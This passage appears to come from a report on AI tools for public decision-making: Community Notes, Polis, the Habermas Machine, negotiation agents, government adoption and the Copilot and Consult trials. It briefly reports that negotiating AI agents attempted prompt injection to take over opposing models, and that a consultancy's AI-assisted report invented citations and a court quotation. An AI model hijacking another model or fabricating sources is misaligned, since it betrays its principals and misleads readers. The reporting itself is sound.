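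At the end of term she records that only 19 pupils attended regularly. The table shows her log with the Brier score for each estimate, where lower is better.

| Estimate | Chance of reaching 24 pupils | Contract it favours | Brier score | Score if 24 had attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first judgement | 80% | One year | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate | 40% | One term | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Her revised judgement | 60% | One term | 0.36 | 0.16 |

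The advice improved her estimate and saved the school £18,000. She would have done even better on this occasion by adopting the model's figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average. But the last column shows that with five more regular pupils, the same advice would have looked harmful. If her notes show that eight of the 11 pupils who dropped out said they missed the bus, the model's objection was sound and the result was not just luck.

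With several dozen entries, she can compare the average scores. If her revised judgements score better than her first ones, consulting the model is probably helping. If the model's own estimates score better still, she is overruling it too often. Reconsidering might have improved her judgement without any AI, so for some decisions she could toss a coin and, on heads, spend the same time reconsidering alone.

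The log can also show early signs of lost skill. If her first judgements score worse over the years, she may be losing her ability to decide unaided, but she may also be facing harder decisions or taking less care because she knows help is coming.

Some experimental evidence supports reviewing outcomes. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more bad advice when they received feedback, though they also received a bonus, which may explain part of the improvement. They learned the answer within seconds, whereas a head teacher waits a term. By then she may wrongly remember having doubted the yearly contract all along, but she can check the first line of the log, which records that she was 80% sure.

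## Helping groups agree and negotiate

The education ministry needs other groups' agreement to offer tutoring in every primary school, unlike the head teacher, who could choose a tutoring contract alone. Some parents want tutoring during lessons and others after school, teachers' unions care about hours and pay, and tutoring firms want long contracts. The ministry could use AI to map these opinions, draft a plan that people on opposing sides would accept, or look for a bargain with the unions and firms.

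### Bridging and Community Notes

If the ministry only counts votes, it may learn only which side turned out more people. Bridging instead ranks statements by their support among people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021.

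Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the system separates a note's helpfulness from its raters' viewpoints. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash. X uses the note's own score, i_n, to decide whether to show the note.

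Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = +1) rate two notes. All the raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 75% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 15% | 75% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 79% | 75% |
| Slant (f_n) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Score (i_n) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

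For note A, the formula gives a value of 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.95 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.15 for right-leaning raters. Note A wins a simple vote because most raters lean left. If X shows only notes that score above 0.4, readers will see note B.

The system has only a record of who rated which notes, with no data on who leans left, and it finds the values that best reproduce those ratings. It also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note with few ratings rarely scores high enough to appear.

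People on both sides can agree on something false, so a high score doesn't prove that a note is accurate. One team checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But in the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), raters who worked together could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting others. This is evidence that the method has a flaw, but not that anyone has exploited it.

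### How AI-written notes have performed

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can now run AI accounts that propose notes, but people still rate them. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single system, which they built, accounted for 52% in June. They also report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, and that 42% of posts with a visible note had no note from a human writer.

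The evidence is mixed on whether the AI notes are better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the seven months to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the reverse when they ran their own AI writer for three months. X showed 13% of the AI writer's 1,614 notes, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts.

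Both results can be right. AI writers receive only posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about any post, including ones that few others will see. This probably makes the AI look better in R Street's comparison. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, a median of 51 against 22. When they recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

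The AI's advantage also depended on the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. This matters because the system is supposed to reward agreement across political lines.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. R Street gives an example in which the AI correctly identified where a cartoon character came from but didn't recognise that the post was a joke.

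Miller and colleagues' system is trained on past ratings. It drafts several notes, predicts which will succeed and deletes a note if its early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, since its notes used only 22% of all ratings. But it also favours whatever raters like, and their approval is the only test a note must pass before X shows it. A slant that raters on both sides missed could therefore appear in half the notes on the platform.

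### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis is an online platform for public discussion where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software estimates the votes people didn't cast and places people who vote alike close together on a map. It then divides them into groups and looks for statements likely to win approval in every group. Consult, the British government's tool for sorting consultation responses, can count how many people raise a theme, but readers can also use a Polis map to infer which opinions the same people tend to hold.

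Suppose the ministry's map has two groups, one three times as large as the other. In the large group, 90% agree that "Tutoring should replace some lessons", but only 20% of the small group do. "No child should miss sport for tutoring" has the support of 70% of the large group and 65% of the small one. The first statement has more support overall, 72.5% against about 69%. A simple bridging score multiplies the two groups' approval rates, which gives 0.18 for the first statement and about 0.46 for the second. The ministry has found something that most people in both groups want, but it still has to decide when to hold the sessions.

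Community Notes places raters along a continuous scale, whereas Polis sorts people into groups that are partly determined by the software. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that Polis maps participants using a method not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their views. Participants also usually choose to take part, so the wider public may not agree where they do.

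Polis is probably most useful for preparing a discussion. vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, used it before a workshop on AI regulation. The online votes revealed five opinion groups, and the organisers used the results to guide the in-person discussion, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

### The Habermas Machine

Votes on short statements leave out people's reasons. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, starts from the reasons and tries to write a statement that a whole group will endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups of about five people. Each question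 took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and sends the leading drafts to the group.
5. The group members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
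6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The election in the fourth step can favour a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose the system predicts that two of five parents prefer tutoring after school, two prefer it during lessons, and one prefers to let each school choose. The four who want a fixed time all rank "let each school choose" second. Three parents therefore prefer it to after-school tutoring and three prefer it to tutoring during lessons, so it beats each alternative even though only one parent ranks it first. The election rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

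The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers made one person in each of 75 groups the mediator, trained them and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

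Participants preferred the statement revised in response to their criticisms over the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revised statements higher when the system had been given their criticisms than when it had not, so people weren't simply favouring whatever came last.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so this is roughly one change of side for every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement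 won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

More people moved towards the majority's view than towards the minority's. AI can be very persuasive, so the researchers checked whether this happened because the statements favoured the majority, and found no link. They also found that the first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as the minority's share of the group, which averaged 29%, and that the revised statements increased that weight to 36%.

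Only 200 of the participants formed a representative sample of the UK population. They met as an online citizens' assembly for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement within groups rose here too. Opinion also moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert witnesses, who are an important part of most citizens' assemblies.

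### Objections to machine-written agreement

Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think discussion should be designed to end in consensus. On this view, a system that searches for the statement most people will endorse may hide a disagreement that the group needs to have. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

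The reply is reasonable, but participants also lose the chance to build relationships, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, because they write alone and never speak to one another. If the ministry needs parents and teachers to run the programme together afterwards, those relationships may matter more than the wording of a statement.

A related objection is that the design contains political choices. The Habermas Machine gives each member's predicted ranking equal weight, but its designers could change the rule to favour minorities. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a model that is instead instructed to count who agrees and respect the majority's decision. Neither rule is neutral, but designers can state their rule openly, which a human mediator may find hard to do.

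The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. If all five parents wrongly believe that tutoring would cost them money, the machine may produce a popular statement based on that mistake.

Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion that used AI, especially if they already distrusted AI. The experiment didn't show participants what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, even a fair system will summarise the views of an unrepresentative group.

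The results for the Habermas Machine come from the team that built it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that team, says the approach still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances. The trials involved only small groups, though the authors think the method could extend to hundreds of people or more. A government would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the system for a national decision.

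*Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove a different limit, the time people need to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It has AI representatives deliberate for them, so a ministry could consult far more people. But the ministry would learn only what the representatives accepted, and would still have to ask the people themselves whether they agreed.

### Negotiation between people and between machines

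The parents in those examples were looking for a shared view. The ministry and the teachers' union may never share one, but they can still reach a deal if they care about different things. Suppose they disagree about pay and the timetable, and each side scores how much it would gain by getting its way on each.

| | Value to the ministry | Value to the union |
|---|---|---|
| Getting its way on pay | 2 | 5 |
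| Getting its way on the timetable | 6 | 3 |
| Meeting halfway on both | 4 | 4 |
| Ministry sets the timetable, union sets pay | 6 | 5 |

When two sides care most about different issues, both can do better by trading concessions than by meeting halfway on each issue. A person can easily spot such a trade when there are only a few issues, but when there are twenty, software could search through thousands of combinations. In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, an AI system would bargain for each side, and a neutral system would look for deals using information that neither side wants to show the other.

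Experiments in which AI systems play every party can test such a design cheaply. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warmer agents tended to do better, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some agents tried prompt injection, planting instructions in a message to take control of the other side's model. The agents had no jobs or reputations to lose, so these results are a poor guide to what a real union would accept. They do show that negotiating software needs protection from the other side's software.

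Results with real people are more informative but cover narrower tasks. In 2022 Meta's CICERO played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and often break them. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Because CICERO was playing to win, this is evidence that AI can bargain well for one side, but it doesn't show whether AI can find a deal that suits everyone.

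*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which some people in divisive online conversations had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. They could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Participants' policy positions did not change.

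### What better drafting cannot fix

A good proposal may still fail because people hide what they would accept. Suppose a tutoring firm would work for as little as £27,000 and a school would pay up to £30,000, so any price in between would suit both. If the firm tells the software that its minimum is £31,000 and the school claims that its limit is £26,000, the software will find no deal. Keeping their answers confidential doesn't solve this, because each side is trying to influence the price the software proposes.

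In 1983 the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens unless an outsider subsidises the deal or forces them to take part. AI does not change this result, but it may help where a third party could check the hidden information. For example, the firm might let a trusted system read its accounts and report only whether it could afford to charge less than £30,000. The school would still have to trust that the accounts were genuine.

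Negotiations can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep a promise. The firm may be willing to lower its price this year if the school renews next year, but refuse the deal because the school could break its promise. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war, even when a settlement would leave everyone better off, because they can't share information or make reliable commitments. Monitoring software could quickly detect that a treaty had been broken, but somebody would still need the power and the will to respond. A country that expects to be much stronger in ten years may also be unable to convince anyone that it will keep today's terms.

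Even a deal that both sides keep may be very unequal. Suppose two parties can share ten units of benefit if they agree. Without a deal, the stronger party would get seven units and the weaker party would get one. A mediator that splits the two extra units equally will give them eight and two. The mediator has treated both sides alike, but the result mostly reflects what each could get without a deal. Having a better alternative, such as a second buyer or a legal right, would help the weaker party more than improving the wording of the agreement.

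### How coordination tools could do harm

People planning to seize power illegally also need to agree and negotiate. They have to find officials who will join them without alerting the others, decide who gets what, and trust one another not to inform the police. Software that introduces likely partners, bargains in secret and monitors promises could make this easier. A government could also use an opinion map to see which of its opponents might unite, then offer one group a concession to keep them apart.

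Tools that make promises believable can do the same for threats. Suppose a large tutoring firm wants to raise its prices by 20% and threatens to leave every school in a region if any school refuses. Head teachers would normally ignore this threat, because leaving would cost the firm too much. But if the firm hands the decision to software and proves that no manager can override it, the threat becomes believable and the schools may give in.

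Automatic enforcement can also lock in a decision before people know enough to make it. The ministry, the unions and the firms might agree on a 15-year programme, with penalties for leaving, before the first pupils have taken a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for making agreements early because nobody yet knows who will benefit, but at that stage it is also unclear what a good agreement would look like. A short term and a review date would keep some of the advantage of agreeing early and reduce the risk.

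80,000 Hours guess that coordination tools will prevent more harm than they cause, because few people are truly malicious and most bad decisions come from mistakes or failures to cooperate. That is plausible for everyday disputes but less reassuring about seizures of power, where a few people could do enormous damage. 80,000 Hours accept that the most powerful groups will get better tools by default, and therefore want to make the tools widely available.

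Wide access would help in some of these cases. The schools could use similar software to organise a joint refusal, and the divided opponents could discover how much they had in common. But the plotters would have access too, and the richest users could still buy more computing power and better data. Even with equal tools, the weaker party in the earlier example would still get two units out of ten.

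Open procedures help outsiders notice problems. X publishes its rating method and data, which let Indicator discover that eight accounts were writing half the visible notes. The data did not show who ran all those accounts or which models they used. Publishing the method also helps attackers plan. For the Habermas Machine, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a draft public information card, which says among other things that the system needs human oversight and does not inform participants about the issue under discussion.

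The ministry could also publish who chose the question, how it recruited the parents, how the software combined their rankings and which drafts were rejected. A parent who suspected bias could then ask an independent group to rerun the process. None of this would expose a private deal between the ministry and a tutoring firm, because that deal would be made outside the public process.

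## Introducing the tools into government and other institutions

The education ministry could find a good tool for each of its problems and still never use any of them. Its lawyers may forbid officials to upload pupils' data, a purchase may take a year to approve, or the only official who understands the software may leave.

### The government adoption gap

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government's slow adoption of AI is becoming dangerous. Companies are adopting AI faster, and she expects the gap to grow. Federal agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems and slow purchasing rules. Their employees gain little by trying something new and risk blame if it fails. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on more of it. If AI improves faster each year, even an agency that stays one year behind will fall further behind in what it can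 do.

A government that falls behind in adopting AI would struggle to respond to the dangers AI creates, because officials could not follow what AI companies were doing or check whether they obeyed the law. Democratic oversight would also weaken, since companies with powerful AI could out-lobby everyone else and one well-equipped agency could gradually take over work from the others. A crisis might then force agencies to adopt AI in a hurry, when the systems are more powerful and fewer companies sell them. Vaintrob accepts that governments may not fall further behind if AI progress stalls or adoption becomes a top national priority.

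Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half the total, while 11 small ones listed 60 between them. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

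These counts are a rough guide. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software, the Defense Department doesn't have to report, and the lists don't show how many people use a system, whether it helps them, or whether the gap with companies is narrowing. The hiring figures are better evidence for Vaintrob's worry. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but Brookings found only 160 full-time ones advertised from the start of 2025 onwards that required AI expertise.

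Agencies also have to explain how they test and monitor "high-impact" systems and how people can appeal. They left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025. Agencies may still have applied the safeguards to these systems, but outsiders can't check.

The definition of "high-impact" has narrowed as well. It used to cover systems that significantly influenced an outcome, but now covers only those that form the principal basis for one. At least 32 systems are no longer classified as high-impact, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that this distinction is weak, since advice can greatly change a decision that a person formally makes.

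### Vaintrob's measures and contingency plans

Vaintrob prefers measures that make AI adoption both faster and safer, rather than a general campaign to speed it up or slow it down. Agencies could pay technical staff more, organise their data, use standard contract terms and accept security approvals that other agencies have granted.

Brookings gives examples of government rules that are poorly suited to AI. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting permission to survey the public about a new tool can take six to nine months, by which time a better model may be available.

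Vaintrob thinks safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis. She proposes funding more testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, setting clear limits on where agencies may use AI, and keeping backup systems with staff who can take over. She would also focus on the agencies that matter most for AI risks, such as those responsible for cybersecurity and export controls.

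Her contingency plans cover two ways this could fail. One is a collapse of state capacity, in which the federal government becomes too ineffective to deal with AI. She suggests preparing independent auditors, building institutions in other countries and working directly with AI companies on safety. These would be weak substitutes for a government, since an auditor without legal powers can inspect only what a company agrees to show.

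The other is rushed, late adoption after a crisis or a sudden change in political priorities. To prepare for this, she proposes standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow quickly, along with tested tools, training programmes and a list of likely failures. One critic points out that agencies would still have to approve and buy the tools and train people to use them, and that these steps cause much of the delay today. The plan would therefore work best if agencies approved the tools and experts in advance.

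### Suppliers, influence and errors at scale

Critics of Vaintrob's proposal worry that a government relying on AI companies will hesitate to restrict them. Vaintrob shares some of this concern, and suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from the government's reliance on it at the country's expense. But she argues that an agency without technical staff is more vulnerable, because it can't compare products or build its own. She also wants to keep the incentives of officials who regulate AI separate from those of officials who buy it.

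Even with technical staff, an institution may find it too expensive to change supplier. Suppose the education ministry could replace its tool with one that costs £30,000 a year, but would have to spend £60,000 on moving its data and retraining staff. Over three years the replacement would cost £150,000, so the ministry would save money by leaving only if its present supplier charged more than £50,000 a year. If keeping its data and test cases in a standard format reduced the £60,000 to £15,000, that threshold would fall to £35,000 a year.

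Such dependence is plausible in the United States, where contractors helped to develop 72% of the AI systems in full use for which agencies disclosed the origin. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reports that public servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot also worried about becoming locked in to one supplier.

A supplier could also influence officials through the tool. An assistant that thousands of officials consult might slightly favour its maker's interests when asked about AI regulation, without any single answer looking wrong. Agencies can check for this with the usual tests for political slant and by comparing models from several companies. The comparison won't help if all the companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation.

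Some critics doubt that better tools would lead to better AI laws, because they think governments lack the will to regulate more than they lack the skill. Supporters of adoption reply that governments need both. A law requiring companies to test their models achieves little if no official can tell whether they have complied. The reply is sound, but it also means adoption will do little for AI safety if politicians decide not to regulate.

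Automated mistakes are the best-documented danger. Software that misapplies a rule can repeat the mistake in every case in the country, rather than in one office's cases as an official would. Brookings cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch failure helped bring down the government.

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than a language model. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then rightly claimed benefits for six months, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government would then demand the benefits back unless the person could show the calculation was wrong.

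To reduce this danger, Vaintrob proposes testing high-stakes systems before use and adopting AI gradually. Critics object that she offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. Gradual adoption does limit how many people a hidden fault can harm, but only if someone looks for faults before each expansion.

### Three evaluations of Copilot

The British civil service has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. In the largest trial, from October to December 2024, 20,000 employees in 12 organisations received licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

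This figure comes from users' own estimates, not from timed work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for the time they thought they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. If the employees who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. The true figure could also be lower because people misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

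The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other employees, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The comparison group makes this better evidence than the 26-minute estimate, but it still depends on what people reported. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work before the trial. The department gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published this evaluation of the paid version.

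The business department asked Copilot users to keep a diary for a week, and its evaluators analysed 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators also counted the time spent as a loss if the user discarded the result or had done the task only because Copilot was available. Generating an image appeared to save 1.5 hours before this adjustment but lost half an hour after it. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

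The evaluators then watched and timed a few people as they worked, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results. The table gives the averages from the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
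|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users made slides almost eight minutes faster, but someone would have had to correct the slides. In the diaries, users reported saving time on data analysis, yet in the observed sessions Copilot users took longer on it and did it worse. There were only 11 sessions, six with Copilot and five without, so one unusually skilled person could have produced any of these differences. The method is still much better than a survey, and a larger version would be well worth funding.

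None of this shows that the departments achieved more. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, although it hadn't designed its evaluation to look for that. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time they saved on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The three evaluations overlap, because both departments took part in the cross-government trial.

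### Sorting consultation responses with Consult

The government's first live trial of Consult, in March 2025, used a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials reviewed and corrected the themes that Consult had matched to each response. Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports that the officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

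The officials' corrections show that Consult's list of themes was incomplete, which the average score does not reflect. Officials used the label "Other", meaning that no listed theme fitted, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". Some officials used "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative tone, so not all 793 uses indicate a missing theme. Officials later found that Consult had proposed most of the missing themes in a longer list but dropped them when it shortened the list.

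The Incubator for AI considers the effect on the results minor because the themes mostly kept their rank. On one question, though, Consult counted the two leading themes 318 and 277 times, while the officials counted them 250 and 329 times. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer from Consult than from the officials.

For a later consultation on disability benefits, the policy team chose the themes from the long list. Reviewers then found that 4.5% of responses fitted none of the themes, whereas reviewers in Scotland had added "Other" to 14%. The subject and the reviewers were different, so the new procedure may not explain the whole improvement. The team also tested Consult on a sample of responses before the department decided whether to use it on all of them. Incubator for AI found that Consult's accuracy did not differ between people who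 reported a disability and those who didn't.

The UK Government says it plans to stop having officials check every response, though they will still review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. The water review probably already worked in a similar way. The experts spent 22 hours checking, which is less than two seconds a response, so they can't have read them all. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, checking every response would have taken about 320 hours.

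Checking a sample is reasonable if the sample is large enough and includes the groups most likely to be harmed by an error. The check matters here because the water review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator (Horton, 2025).

### The Deloitte report

In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that didn't exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosing that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

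The check that failed was simply to look up each source before accepting the report. One person could check 140 references in less than two working days, at five minutes each. Deloitte should have done this before delivery, and the department could have repeated it before publication. Because the original report didn't disclose the use of AI, the department had less reason to suspect invented sources.

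If a report keeps a claim after its only source turns out not to exist, replacing the reference is not enough, because readers need to know what the claim was originally based on. A contract can require the supplier to disclose any use of AI, provide the passage that supports each important claim and repay the fee if sources are invented. The department that accepted the report would still have to answer to the public for it.

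### A procedure for introducing one tool

An institution can avoid many of these failures by starting with one task that staff repeat often. Suppose the education ministry receives 12,000 applications a year for tutoring grants from eligible schools, plus some from ineligible ones. The ministry has chosen a model and restricted its permissions, and now wants the model to recommend which applications to approve.

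The ministry first records a baseline, without which it couldn't tell whether the tool had made anything better. It times staff as they work, because their later estimates may be wrong, and finds that an application takes 20 minutes. A senior panel then rechecks a sample and finds that staff wrongly refuse 3% of eligible schools.

Before the trial, the ministry also decides that the tool may wrongly refuse no more than 3% of eligible schools overall and 5% in any important group, and sets a separate limit for wrong approvals. If it set these limits after seeing the savings, it would be tempted to choose ones the tool could meet.

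In a blind trial like the health authority's, the tool and the staff assess the same applications separately for two months, and only the staff's decisions count. A later trial in which the staff see the tool's recommendations would show how well they catch its mistakes. The UK Government describes both kinds of test for the transport department's consultation tool. The table shows what the ministry might find.

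| Eligible schools | Applications in the trial | Wrongly refused by staff | Wrongly refused by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rural schools | 60 | 2 (3%) | 9 (15%) |
| Other schools | 540 | 16 (3%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| All | 600 | 18 (3%) | 12 (2%) |

The tool makes fewer mistakes than the staff overall but exceeds the limit on mistakes for small rural schools. Perhaps it misreads applications from schools that teach several year groups together. The ministry could use it for other schools and have staff handle applications from small rural ones until the supplier has fixed the fault and the tool has passed a new trial.

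Each tool should have one named official who is responsible for it and has the authority to switch it off without asking the supplier. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*, the tool it describes makes no policy decisions. But someone still decides how far to rely on the tool's results, and the public should know who.

A school that the ministry refuses should receive the reason in plain language and be able to appeal to a person who hasn't seen the tool's recommendation. The ministry should also recheck a random sample of refusals from each group, because some wrongly refused schools won't appeal. If the ministry had used the tool for all schools, it would have wrongly refused about 180 small rural schools a year. If only one in ten of those had appealed, the ministry would have received 18 appeals and might have thought the problem was small.

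The last requirement is the ability to stop using the tool, and it limits how much money the ministry can save. Staff spend 4,000 hours a year assessing the 12,000 applications by hand. If reviewing each of the tool's recommendations takes five minutes, they need only 1,000 hours. But if the ministry cuts its staff to match and then has to switch the tool off, those who remain can handle only a quarter of the applications. The ministry could instead move the spare staff to work that can wait, and have them assess some applications without the tool every few months so that they remember how.

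## Measuring whether productivity and decisions improve

The education ministry can tell whether its grants tool works because each school is either eligible or not. Policy briefings have no correct answer to check them against. If analysts write briefings with AI and say the work goes faster, the ministry still doesn't know whether the briefings are better, or whether ministers make better decisions after reading them.

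### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose an analyst who used to spend ten hours on a briefing now spends eight. She has saved time, and if she uses it to write five briefings a week instead of four, her output has also risen. But the five may be worse than the four were, and even if they aren't, the minister may only have time to read four. If he reads the fifth and cancels a weak education contract because of it, the briefing has changed a decision. Results improve only if pupils do better under whatever replaces the contract.

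Studies of AI at work mostly measure time, output or quality, because these are the easiest to track. But a gain in one of these may not lead to gains in the others, or to better decisions and results. The case for building decision tools early depends on these last two, so a study showing that people write faster with AI is only indirect evidence for it.

### The first trials

In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People with ChatGPT finished sooner and got higher marks from graders, and the weaker writers gained most. The tasks were exercises, so no decision depended on them.

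Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. But consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because the model would handle it badly. The researchers call the uneven boundary of a model's abilities a "jagged frontier". Policy work probably falls on both sides of it, and an analyst can't always tell which side a task is on.

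*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial involving 16 software developers and 246 tasks from their real work. The developers had worked on the projects for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest models.

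Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

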